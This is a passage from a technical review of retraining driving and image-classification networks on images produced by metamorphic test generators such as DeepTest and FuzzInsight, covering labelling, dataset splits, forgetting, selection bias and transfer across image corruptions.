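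Realism helps less consistently than Attaoui and colleagues suggest. Removing the GAN from DESIGNATE lowered its scores, but adding one to DeepJanus, a rival generator, lowered its street score from 0.87 to 0.86 and left its Mars score unchanged at 0.50.

Of the methods compared, TACTIC is the closest to DeepTest. It changes the weather in existing photographs and uses neuron coverage to encourage variety. Retraining on its images gave 0.84 on streets, the same as 100 more passes without new images. Attaoui and colleagues found that TACTIC's rain and daytime snow had erased the cars from the images, so the network's large errors there came from the faulty images. This flaw may explain the retraining result better than the use of coverage does. It also shows why someone should look at the worst violations before adding them to the training data.

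The equivalent rule for steering would keep an altered image only if the network steers badly on it and its features differ enough from those of the images already kept. On a recording such as HMB_3, where neighbouring frames are nearly identical, this rule would discard many of the near-duplicate foggy images that random selection includes.

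## Labelling the new images and mixing them into training

Copying the seed image's angle as the label for a new image takes no extra work, but the label is right only if the alteration leaves the correct steering unchanged.

### When the seed image's angle still holds

Fog, blur and brightness change how the road looks but not where it is in the picture. A driver may slow down in fog, but the bend has the same radius, so the steering angle recorded in clear weather is still about right. If an alteration hides the road, as thick fog can, the recorded angle still applies, but the network can't work it out from the image. It can only learn an average angle for thick fog.

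Shifts, rotations and shears move the road within the picture, and the correct label depends on what the alteration is meant to imitate. Suppose a program shifts a photograph of a straight road 50 pixels to the right. The result could represent a camera that has slipped in its mount, in which case the car is still in its lane and the driver's recorded steering angle is correct. The same picture could also represent a car that has turned slightly to the left and needs to steer right.

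Tian and colleagues assume that the steering angle should barely change under small shifts, rotations and shears, but they tested changes as large as 100-pixel shifts, 30-degree rotations and sixfold enlargement.

Some alterations change the label by a known rule. Mirroring a road image, for example, reverses the sign of the steering angle. Even simple rules can be wrong, though. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training*, rotated the images by 180 degrees and relabelled the 6s as 9s and the 2s as 5s. But a 2 turned upside down still looks like a 2, and only its mirror image resembles a 5.

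### DeepTest's filter and its false alarms

DeepTest's filter for simple transformations works setting by setting. For a rotation of 12 degrees, for example, it requires

|MSE on the transformed images − MSE on the originals| ≤ ε

If the rotation changes the correct angle on many images, a network that steers correctly will output angles that differ from the copied ones. The MSE will rise, and the rotation will be excluded.

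The MSE also rises when the copied angles are right and the network steers badly, so the filter would discard a blur setting that ruins the steering on most images, which is the kind of failure most worth repairing. The choice of ε also matters a lot. At λ = 5, widening it from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the number of reported failures from 95 to 641.

The 130 false alarms that Tian and colleagues found by hand were spread unevenly:

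| Source of the images | Reported failures | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations, filtered | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
| Coverage-guided search | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |
| All | 6,339 | 130 | 2.1% |

The overall share of false alarms is low mainly because fog accounts for 70% of the reports. The share is highest for the simple transformations, even though only they went through the filter. The paper illustrates two false alarms, a 50-pixel shift and a shear.

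The 2.1% doesn't measure the share of wrong labels in a retraining set, because Tian and colleagues checked whether the network's predicted angle was safe, not whether the copied angle was correct. They also checked only the reported failures. If a shifted image has the wrong copied angle and the network predicts that same angle, the image passes the λ rule, so they would not have checked it.

### Shifting the view and correcting the angle

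Bojarski and colleagues treated a shifted view as a car out of position, and changed the steering label to match. The left and right cameras supplied two real off-centre views. For other shifts, and for all rotations, the team used software to warp the image from the nearest camera, assuming that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground and everything above it is infinitely far away. This assumption distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings, but they found that this wasn't a big problem for training. They drew the size of each shift and rotation from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers.

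The new label was a steering command that would return the car to the desired position and heading in two seconds. The paper doesn't give the formula, but a simplified version shows what the label depends on. Suppose the car curves towards the lane centre for half of the distance and curves back by the same amount for the other half. For an offset of d metres, a speed of v metres per second and a return time of t seconds, the first curve needs

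1/r = 4d/(vt)²

in addition to whatever the road itself requires. With an offset of half a metre and a return time of two seconds, this is 0.005 at 36 km/h, a turn with a radius of 200 metres. At 72 km/h it is 0.00125, a radius of 800 metres. So the correct label depends on the car's speed, which a single image doesn't show.

A plain pixel shift also gets the geometry wrong for an off-centre car. When a car moves sideways, the road just in front of it shifts a lot in the image and the horizon hardly at all. Shifting every pixel equally looks more like a change of heading. Neither problem arises in a simulator, because an expert controller that knows the car's exact position can supply the steering angle.

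### What a wrong label costs

Wrong labels pull a steering network's predictions towards them. Suppose the right angle for a group of similar images is 5 degrees, but 30% of them carry a label of 0. If the network predicts the angle a for all of them, its average squared error in training is

0.7 × (a − 5)² + 0.3 × (a − 0)²

The average squared error is lowest where its slope, 1.4(a − 5) + 0.6a, is zero, which gives a = 3.5. In general, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the labels. A classifier is less exposed to this problem, because if 30% of the pictures of a 7 are labelled 1, 7 is still the most likely answer.

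Testing on images labelled in the same way hides the damage. In this example, a network that predicts the correct 5 degrees gets an MSE of 7.5 against the faulty labels, while one that predicts 3.5 gets 5.25. The less accurate network scores better, so a fall in error on generated images indicates improvement only if their labels are right.

Label errors can harm training even when they average out to zero. Suppose the program shifts half of the images left and half right, as if the car were out of position, and copies the seed angle for all of them. The labels are right on average, but each image shows which way the view has shifted, so the network learns to carry straight on when the car is off-centre. DAVE-2's corrected labels were meant to prevent this.

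### Images that nobody could label

Some generated images are so damaged that no label makes sense. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) examined images from DeepXplore and two other generators. On average, 42% were invalid, and in the worst case all of a generator's images were invalid. Invalid images can also inflate neuron coverage. On one small digit network, 100 valid DeepXplore images activated 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 81%.

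Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested five generators on three classification tasks and found a much lower rate of invalid images, with automated checks accepting 84% of them as valid. Only DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which adds noise to images, appear in both studies, so the difference may come from the choice of generators. Riccio and Tonella also recruited 220 people to judge the images, and the automated checks agreed with them 78% of the time. An image counts as valid here if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task, even if it looks unrealistic. A valid image can still have the wrong label, because the generators did not always preserve the original one.

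Automated checks of this kind have a serious drawback for steering, because they can reject images that would be useful for retraining. Both studies used variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images. They are bad at reconstructing images unlike their training data, so the software rejects any image whose reconstruction falls below a chosen quality. If the recordings are all sunny, it may reject a foggy road, even though an engineer would want to add that image because the recordings contain no fog. Riccio and Tonella saw a version of this problem when their checks struggled with simple images that differed from the original dataset but that people could still recognise.

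Later work still relies on human judgement. *Test Input Validation for Vision based DL Systems* (2025) warns that metamorphic testing can produce invalid images, and proposes active learning, in which software selects images for people to judge and learns from their answers. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning* compares three kinds of image generator on five classification tasks, with 364 human evaluations. Variational autoencoders were good enough for handwritten digits, but diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, produced more valid failures for complex photographs.

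In *A Scenario-Based Functional Testing Approach to Improving DNN Performance* (2023), Zhu, Tran and colleagues checked their test images by hand. Their network finds traffic cones for a driverless racing car, and they altered 100 test photographs in seven ways, including adding fog, rain and water on the lens. Where a person could no longer recognise a cone, for instance in thick fog, they deleted that cone's label and kept the image. A steering image has only one label, so an engineer would have to discard the whole image if a person could no longer tell where the road goes. A reasonable test would be to show people the altered image without the original and ask which way, and roughly how sharply, the road bends.

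### The starting weights and the share of new images

An engineer can retrain the network from random weights on all the old and new images, or fine-tune it by training the existing weights for a few more passes. Fine-tuning takes much less computation, but the result depends more on the mix of images in those passes.

The mix can be written as a weighted loss:

L = (1 − w) × MSE on clean images + w × MSE on altered images

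The weight w sets how much the altered images count in training. If the engineer simply pools n clean and m altered images, w is m/(n + m), so 600 altered images added to 5,400 clean ones get a weight of 0.1. The engineer can give the altered images more influence by raising w or by showing them to the network more often.

Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, varied the share of altered images while keeping the size of the training set fixed. They trained one digit classifier on 1,500 or 15,000 images, and a second on the same set with some images replaced by altered versions of others in the set. The second classifier did better for each of five alterations, with altered images making up between 3% and 25% of the set. However, they report p-values for only one setting per alteration, give no accuracy figures,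 and claim an advantage only "under certain settings", so the settings shown may be the favourable ones.

Chen and colleagues argue that a classifier learns more from a seed image and its altered version together, because the pair shows that the alteration doesn't change the label. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they didn't train a classifier on altered images without the seeds. But an engineer may as well keep the seeds in the training set, since that takes no extra effort.

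The shares in other experiments vary enormously:

| Experiment | Task | Starting weights | Altered or generated share of the retraining images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues, DeepXplore | Digits | Trained | 0.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Digits | Random | 3–25% |
| Attaoui and colleagues | Street segmentation | Trained | Up to 23% |
| Zhu and colleagues, first round | Cone detection | Trained | At least 50% |
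| Kim and colleagues | Steering | Trained | Apparently 100% |

None of these experiments compares different shares of new images in the training data for a steering network, so there is no good evidence for a particular share. An engineer would have to try several and choose between them using a validation set that includes both clean and altered images.

### Penalising violations directly

The weighted loss compares each prediction with a label. A consistency loss adds a penalty when the network's prediction changes under a transformation T that should leave it alone:

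L = MSE on clean images + μ × (1/n) Σ (f(T(xᵢ)) − f(xᵢ))²

Here f is the network's prediction and μ sets the strength of the penalty. If the network predicts 5 degrees in clear weather and 1 degree in fog, the penalty for that image is 16μ. This retraining directly reduces violations of the metamorphic relation. The penalty doesn't require a recorded angle, so it also works on road images from cars that didn't log their steering. For a mirrored image, whose angle should have the opposite sign, the term becomes (f(T(x)) + f(x))².

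The penalty can't replace the error on labelled images, because a network that predicts 3 degrees in both clear weather and fog incurs no penalty, even if the driver steered 5. A large μ can also make the clear-weather predictions worse, because the network can close the gap by moving a good clear-weather prediction towards a bad foggy one. To limit this, the software can treat the clear-weather prediction as fixed and adjust only the foggy one.

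FixMatch, one of four algorithms that Mostafa and colleagues used, does something similar for classifiers. It classifies a mildly altered image and, if the confidence score is high enough, uses the predicted class as the label for a strongly altered version. A steering network that outputs a single angle gives no confidence score, although disagreement between several trained copies could be used instead. AugMix, an augmentation method for classifiers, also includes a consistency term. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report using a consistency term for steering.

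### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on new images can damage what the network already does well. Each update changes the weights to reduce the error on the current images, but the network uses the same weights for its clear-weather predictions. If the retraining set contains no clear-weather images, the loss doesn't penalize making those predictions worse. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is rehearsal, which means keeping some of the original images in the retraining set.

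Forgetting can show up as a higher MSE on clean images, or as failures in conditions that the network used to handle. The total number of failures can fall even when retraining causes new ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images fail before retraining and 60 fail afterwards. Retraining may have fixed 40 failures and caused none, or fixed 70 and caused 30. To find out, an engineer has to re-test the images that used to pass and count how many now fail.

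DeepTest's λ rule can make forgetting look like improvement, because the rule's limit rises with the clean MSE. If retraining raises the clean MSE from 9 to 12 square degrees, the limit at λ = 5 rises from 45 to 60, and some images will pass even though the steering hasn't improved. Comparisons of the network before and after retraining should use the old limit for both.

### Testing and retraining in rounds

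Retraining may fix failures under some conditions and expose or cause weaknesses under others, so some researchers repeat the process. Zhu and colleagues did two rounds with their cone detector. They measured its performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and falls when the network misses cones or reports false ones. The original network scored 90.1% on the 100 ordinary test photographs and 87.9% on the altered ones.

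In the first round, they fine-tuned it on altered versions of 10% of the 644 training photographs, together with another 10% left unaltered. The scores changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Condition | Change |
|---|---|
| Bright light | +6.7 |
| Fog | +2.0 |
| Rain | +1.9 |
| Lens flare | +1.4 |
| Darkness | +0.6 |
| Water on the lens | −0.3 |
| Motion blur | −1.0 |

The average gain is 1.6 points, and more than half of it comes from bright light alone. Zhu and colleagues conclude that rehearsal prevented forgetting, but these figures don't include the unaltered photographs, where forgetting would be easiest to see. The small losses are in conditions that the retraining apparently covered, so forgetting is not the obvious explanation for them.

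When they looked at the remaining errors, they found that the network was bad at detecting orange cones, a problem that had little to do with the weather. Orange cones made up 65 of the 4,738 cones in the training data but 96 of the 520 in the test photographs. For the second round, they made synthetic images by recolouring blue cones orange, and tried adding five amounts, from 10% to 50% of the size of the original training set. The best amount was 30%, which raised the score on orange cones from 50.1% to 65.8%. It also beat adding 145 new photographs of real orange cones, though the synthetic set was larger, at about 190 images.

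The 30% peak is weak evidence for a general rule. Zhu and colleagues chose it using the same test images they used to report the gain, and all 800 of those images came from only 100 photographs. The diagnosis is more useful, because adding more fog and rain would not have given the network many more orange cones to learn from.

Mostafa and colleagues, in a student project at the Technical University of Munich, automated the loop and ran it for 30 rounds on image classifiers. In each round, the software tested the network on a set of transformations, found the ones it failed, and trained it for two passes with those transformations. For comparison, they trained networks with the standard augmentations of four learning algorithms, including FixMatch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they also ran a version of the loop that used the transformations regardless of the test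 results. The averages over the four algorithms were:

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Metamorphic tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard augmentation | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10, transformations regardless of results | 60.3% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10, failed transformations | 63.3% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100, standard augmentation | 12.0% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-100, failed transformations | 11.0% | 72.5% |

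On CIFAR-10, concentrating on the failed transformations raised the pass rate by 9 points compared with either alternative, but lowered accuracy by 4 points compared with standard augmentation. On CIFAR-100, the average pass rate didn't change. The abstract's claim of an average gain of 17 points doesn't match either result.

The networks were also poor to begin with. Accuracy was the share of images for which the right class was among the network's top five predictions, so random guessing would score 50% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. One CIFAR-100 network trained with standard augmentation passed every metamorphic test even though its accuracy was only 6%. It may have been making nearly the same prediction for every picture, a danger that Mostafa and colleagues point out.

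Those experiments used few labelled images. When Mostafa and colleagues used 90% of CIFAR-100 as labelled training data, networks trained with and without the loop passed every test, and average accuracy was 26.3% with the loop and 24.8% without it. They conclude that ordinary augmentation may be just as good when labels are plentiful. Steering data is closer to this case, because a recording supplies the driver's angle for every frame. However, the comparison is a weak guide to a well-trained steering network because both accuracies are so low.

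## Testing on conditions absent from retraining

A retrained network usually does well on images like those it was retrained on. To find out whether it has become more robust in general, an engineer has to test it on images that differ from the retraining data. Suppose the engineer retrains a steering network on foggy and rainy versions of drives A and B. The table lists four tests for this network, from least to most demanding.

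| Test images | Example | What else could explain a lower error |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the same generator | Other frames of A and B, in fog and rain | The network has learned the roads of A and B |
| New drives | Drive C, in fog and rain | It has learned how this program paints fog and rain |
| Held-out transformations | Drive C, blurred or darkened | Blur and darkness happen to resemble fog and rain |
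| Naturally recorded conditions | A drive through real fog | That recording happens to suit the network |

A network that improves on the generator's images but not on other altered images has overfitted to the test generator. Only tests on held-out transformations and natural recordings can detect this. The held-out transformations should also be applied to images from a new drive, because a network retrained on foggy images of one drive may do better on blurred images of the same drive simply because it has trained on images of that road.

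### Keeping each drive on one side of the split

Splitting video frames at random, as Tian and colleagues did for DeepTest, lets a network score well by remembering near-identical neighbours of the test images. *Learning a CNN-based End-to-End Controller for a Formula Racecar* (2017) also describes a random 60/20/20 split of 12,097 frames, recorded at about eight a second. With that split, 84% of test frames would have an immediate neighbour in the training set.

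*Event-based Vision meets Deep Learning on Steering Prediction for Self-driving Cars* (2018) warns that random splits give over-optimistic results for this reason. It divides each recording into alternating blocks of 40 seconds for training and 20 seconds for testing. At 50 km/h a car covers about 280 metres in 20 seconds, so most test frames are well away from any training frame. But the weather, the light and often the type of road are still the same in the training and test blocks.

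*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three ways of splitting video into training and test sets for a different task, separating the colour of surfaces from the light falling on them. The score, in decibels (higher is better), was 17.65 with randomly split frames, 17.28 with the earlier part of each scene for training and the later part for testing, and 16.16 with entirely new scenes. In mean squared error, splitting each scene by time gave an error only about 9% higher than the random split did, while new scenes gave one roughly 40% higher. Testing a steering network on held-out blocks of the same drive may therefore miss most of the extra error it would make on a new drive.

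A bad split can also hide the difference between two methods. In *TEMPEST* (2026), which is about recognising drivers from how they drive, an older network called DriverRep and the new one both scored over 99.8% on one dataset with random splits. When the networks were trained on earlier data and tested on later data, DriverRep fell to 33.35% and the new network to 91.21%. An experiment comparing retraining with ordinary augmentation could likewise show no difference because both networks have memorised the test road.

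Training and test data from separate drives can still overlap if the drives use the same streets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the training and test sets of two popular driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, often cover the same places, and that mapping networks performed significantly worse when researchers separated the sets geographically. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) divided the map into cells about 50 metres across and assigned linked recording sessions to the same part of the data. Some clusters of linked sessions were so large that it was hard to keep the same mix of driving conditions in the smaller parts.

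Splitting by drive leaves far fewer independent observations than frames. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), 3,769 validation frames from the KITTI driving dataset come from only 45 drives, 21 of which are in the test part. The paper also notes that repeating a random split five times adds no independent evidence, since each split rearranges the same frames. The Udacity training data has just five recordings, so an engineer could retrain five times, leaving out a different recording each time. That would give only five results to compare, but five is a more accurate sample size than the thousands of frames.

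Altered images must stay in the same dataset as their seed images, as *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) requires for augmented data. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019), a review of medical imaging, explains that if researchers augment first and split afterwards, versions of one original can end up in both the training and test sets. For steering, the safe order is to assign drives to training or testing, then choose seed images within each, and only then add fog.

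### Failures that disappear by chance

Engineers often re-test a retrained network on the images that made the old one fail. This test is biased, even with a perfect split by drive, because the old network's failures are partly due to chance.

A network might fail on 200 of 1,000 altered images. A second network, trained on the same data and differing only in the random seed that sets its starting weights, might also fail on 200 of the 1,000, including 100 that the first network failed on.

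| | Second network passes | Second network fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network passes | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| First network fails | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The second network passes half of the 200 images that the first network failed, but it fails 100 images that the first network passed. It therefore still fails 200 of the 1,000 images in total. An engineer who re-tests only the old failures would miss the 100 new ones.

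The effect is strongest for images close to the error limit. If the limit is 5 degrees and a network's error is 5.2 degrees, a small random change in its weights may be enough to turn a failure into a pass. Other images go from passing to failing, but they were never in the failure set.

Testing on all 1,000 images removes the bias, provided that none of them were used in retraining. It also helps to train a control network from the same starting weights, for the same number of extra passes, but without the new images. If the retrained network passes 140 of the 200 old failures and the control passes 100, the new images account for about 40 of the repairs, and the other 100 would probably have happened anyway. The control has to follow the same procedure as the retrained network, because a fine-tuned copy usually shares more failures with the original than a network trained from scratch does.

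### FuzzInsight's gain of 77 points

The largest recent result on retraining has both problems: shared seed images and a test set made of old failures. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) tested image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100). Their generator altered images with fog, rain, blur, brightness and similar changes, guiding the search with one of seven coverage criteria. Three criteria count neuron activity, and four measure how unusual an image is to the network.

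Each classifier was retrained on the failures found with one criterion and tested on failures found with the others. Average accuracy on these images rose from 2.8% to 80.4%. The differences between criteria were small, which fits the earlier evidence that coverage is a poor guide to choosing training images. Accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points on average.

The starting figure of 2.8% is weak evidence of how fragile the classifiers were. The generator kept an image as a failure only if the classifier got it wrong, so accuracy on those images should be close to zero. A second classifier trained with another random seed would probably also score well above 2.8%, as in the invented example, but Vekariya and colleagues didn't include one. Selection bias therefore probably explains some of the 77.5-point gain, though it is unlikely to explain all of a gain this large.

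Shared seed images are probably a bigger problem. The seeds were all the original test images that the classifier got right, and every criterion drew on the same pool. Vekariya and colleagues call the evaluation sets "disjoint", but they don't describe assigning each seed to only one side. With their new method for choosing seeds, Equalized Sampling, each search used most of the pool on three of the four datasets. If two searches each use a share u of the seeds, at least 2u − 1 of the pool must appear in both. Dividing by u gives the smallest possible share of one set's seeds that also occur in the other:

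| Dataset | Seeds used by a search | Smallest possible overlap | Accuracy on failures, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.4% → 85.4% |
| GTSRB | 83.1% | 79.7% | 1.1% → 77.9% |
| MNIST | 79.0% | 73.4% | 2.7% → 89.4% |
| SVHN | 48.8% | 0% | 7.1% → 68.6% |

(The share for MNIST follows from the published average over the four datasets.) For nearly every CIFAR-100 test image, the retraining set contains another image made from the same photograph, with the same label. The classifier may have learned to recognise those particular photographs when they are altered. SVHN, where the overlap could be smallest, also has the smallest gain, but the four datasets differ in too many other ways for this to show whether the overlap explains the gains.

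TensorFuzz, an older method for choosing seeds, concentrates on about 10% of the pool on CIFAR-100. Retraining on its failures raised accuracy by only about 24 points, compared with 84 for Equalized Sampling, and cut accuracy on the original test images by 42.8 points. Vekariya and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a narrow set of seeds, which is plausible. But the searches for retraining and testing inputs may also share few seeds when each uses only 10% of the pool, so the test may have been harder. Dividing the seeds between retraining and testing before running either search would distinguish between the two explanations.

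The check on the original test images isn't independent either, because the classifier trained on altered versions of those images with their correct labels. This breaks the rule that altered images stay on the same side of the train/test split as their originals. Vekariya and colleagues argue that the check is independent because they didn't retrain on the original test set, but that is true only of the unaltered images.

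Accuracy on the CIFAR-100 test set could mislead because the classifier was retrained on altered copies of images from that set. It originally got 7,400 of the 10,000 test images right, and these became the seeds for the altered copies. After retraining, its accuracy on the test set rose by about 3.6 points, or 360 images, so it must now get right at least 360 of the 2,600 images it used to get wrong, none of which were seeds. The classifier may have learned something general, but any newly trained classifier would get some of those 2,600 right by chance and would normally get a similar number of the 7,400 wrong. Training on altered copies of the 7,400 could have prevented those new errors, which would raise the total without making the classifier any better on new photographs.

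A better check would set aside half of the test images before the search begins and never alter them for retraining. Even then, the experiment would cover only new images altered in the same ways, since all seven searches used the same set of transformations. It couldn't show whether training on fog and rain helps with other conditions.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

The classic experiment on that question comes from Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained image classifiers from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories, each network on one type of distortion, and then tested every network on every distortion. Each network beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. On the other distortions, this training helped slightly in a few cases and worsened performance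 in some.

In the most striking failure, networks trained on one of two kinds of noise that look much alike to people performed near chance on the other. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. Geirhos and colleagues also trained two networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two noises each time. Both networks reached high accuracy on everything they had trained on, but only 11–14% on the missing noise. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

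That result is evidence against the idea that a varied enough retraining set will prepare a network for conditions absent from it. However, noise was among the hardest distortions for every network, and a steering network faces different distortions. So the failure to transfer between two types of noise doesn't prove that training on fog won't help in snow.

The closest equivalent for steering uses adversarial changes instead of weather. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, retrained three steering networks on images from each of five attacks and tested each result against all five. IT-FGSM shifts the pixels a few times in the direction that moves the prediction. Opt searches for a small change that does the same, and AdvGAN trains a second network to produce the change. The universal versions of Opt and AdvGAN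 aim for a single pattern that works on every image. An attack succeeds if it moves the prediction by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The success rates against DAVE-2 were:

| Retrained on | IT-FGSM | Opt | Opt, universal | AdvGAN | AdvGAN, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| IT-FGSM | 12.0% | 98.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Opt | 16.0% | 90.3% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
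| Opt, universal | 11.2% | 92.1% | 100% | 99.7% | 94.0% |
| AdvGAN | 15.0% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| AdvGAN, universal | 13.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 89.5% |

Retraining DAVE-2 made only IT-FGSM, the weakest attack, much less successful, whichever attack the retraining images came from. The other four attacks still succeeded at least 89% of the time. The same was true of the other two networks, Epoch and a version of VGG-16 adapted for steering. On ordinary test images, DAVE-2's RMSE rose by 6–10%.

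In these figures, retraining on AdvGAN images didn't protect the network even from AdvGAN, whereas Geirhos and colleagues found that training on one distortion fixes that distortion and leaves the others. The likely reason is that Deng and colleagues generated new attacks against each retrained network. When they reused changes made for one network on another, the success rate averaged only 4%, so rates near 100% after retraining suggest new changes designed for the new weights. Fog doesn't adapt to the network, but a test generator does when an engineer runs it again after retraining, so a network can handle all the old failures correctly while a new search still finds many others.

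IT-FGSM's success rate fell after retraining on any of the attacks, so the fall could be real transfer or just an effect of training again. This test also needed a control network, retrained without attack images, to distinguish the two.

### When gains do transfer

Training on some transformations does help with others, and the best explanation so far is that they change the image in similar ways. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that training a classifier on geometric changes such as shifts made it more robust to motion blur, which it had never trained on, while training on colour changes did not. Their augmentation overlays several altered copies of a picture, so shifted copies produce an image that looks blurred.

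To measure similarity, they apply a transformation t to a set of images and record how much it changes the features in a trained network's last hidden layer, averaged over the images. Call the result f(t). The distance between an augmentation method and a test corruption c is then

d = min ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

where the minimum is over many random samples a from the augmentation method, and the mean is over random samples of the corruption. Taking the minimum means that the method counts as close if even one of its samples resembles the corruption. Mintun and colleagues chose this because rare examples seem to be enough. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

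They trained classifiers with 512 combinations of simple augmentations and tested them on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between error and the distance from augmentation to corruption was above 0.6, so augmentations closer to a corruption tended to give lower errors on it. Brightness was an exception, and the distance measure also failed to predict how well one popular augmentation method did in fog. Brightness changes and fog are both standard in steering tests, so the measure would need checking on steering images before anyone relied on it.

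Next, they built a new benchmark from corruptions that are far from those in ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test for classifiers. The new corruptions were about as hard for an ordinary classifier, with an error of 57.7% compared with 58.1% on ImageNet-C. The table shows how far five augmentation methods reduced the error on each, in percentage points:

| Augmentation method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
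|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every gain shrank on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, but by very different amounts. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, and AugMix, which mixes many simple changes, did equally well on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix kept 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept about 12%.

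This result is more hopeful than the one from 2018, because broad augmentation partly carried over to corruptions chosen to be unlike the benchmark. It also makes a held-out transformation harder to choose, since holding out motion blur is a weak test if the retraining set contains another kind of blur. Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting the transformations into training, validation and test sets, with dissimilar ones in the last two. For steering, that could mean retraining on fog and rain, using blur to choose settings such as the share of altered images, and keeping brightness changes for the final test. Low contrast would be a poor choice for that test, because fog also lowers contrast.

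Recent work on driving networks supports the same conclusion, though neither of the following experiments retrains a network on its own failures. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) proposes a method for handling a moved camera without training on altered views. The method helped when the camera's pitch or height changed, but less when the camera moved a metre along the car's length. A rival system, VR-Drive, which trains on artificial views from other positions, was the most robust to every change tested. This supports training on altered images when the network will face the same kind of change in use.

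The method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adjusts networks to new conditions while they are running. Averaged over six driving networks, it recovered these shares of the performance lost to each condition:

| Condition | Error in the planned path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |

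The method works more than twice as well in fog as in snow when judged by the planned path, so a result in fog alone would have been a poor guide to the other conditions. The ranking of conditions also depends on the measure, since the method works best for brightness when judged by collisions.

### Recorded weather

All of these transformations are artificial, and a network that does well in artificial fog may not do well in real fog. Mintun and colleagues report that two studies from 2020 reached conflicting conclusions on whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to natural ones. They suggest this may be because one study's synthetic corruptions resembled the natural ones more closely than the other's did, but they didn't test this.

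Unlike a generated image, a recording made in real fog comes with the steering angle a driver actually chose in that fog, so the engineer can measure the error directly, without assuming that the clear-weather angle still applies. But natural recordings usually differ in more than one respect. The steering dataset in *Event-based Vision meets Deep Learning* has about 12 hours of driving, divided into day, bright sun, evening and night, but the routes differ as well as the light. If a network makes larger errors at night, the cause could be the darkness or the road. Comparing the original and retrained networks on the same night recording keeps the road constant, but the engineer still needs night recordings from several roads to show that the retrained network handles darkness better, not just one particular road.

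## Comparing with ordinary data augmentation

When retraining lowers a steering network's error, the improvement can come from the extra footage, from the transformations, or from choosing images on which the network fails. Only choosing failures requires a test generator, so an experiment has to separate its effect from those of the other two.

### Equal images and equal training

A fair comparison trains four networks from the same starting weights for the same number of steps. One network uses only the original data. The others also get equal numbers of new images from the same new drives: unaltered frames for one, randomly transformed frames for another, and failure-inducing frames for the last. The engineer then tests all four on foggy images of roads that none of them trained on. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

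| Training data | MSE in fog | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.18 | |
| Plus unaltered new frames | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Plus randomly transformed frames | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Plus failure-inducing frames | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Of the total gain of 0.08, 0.03 came from more footage, 0.04 from the transformations and only 0.01 from selecting failures. A paper that reported only the top and bottom rows could credit the whole gain to testing. DeepTest's experiment can't provide this breakdown because it included neither the unaltered frames nor a set of selected failures.

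A gap of 0.01 could also be luck. Suppose that training the same network repeatedly gives MSEs with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the engineer trains each network n times, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

0.01 × √(2/n)

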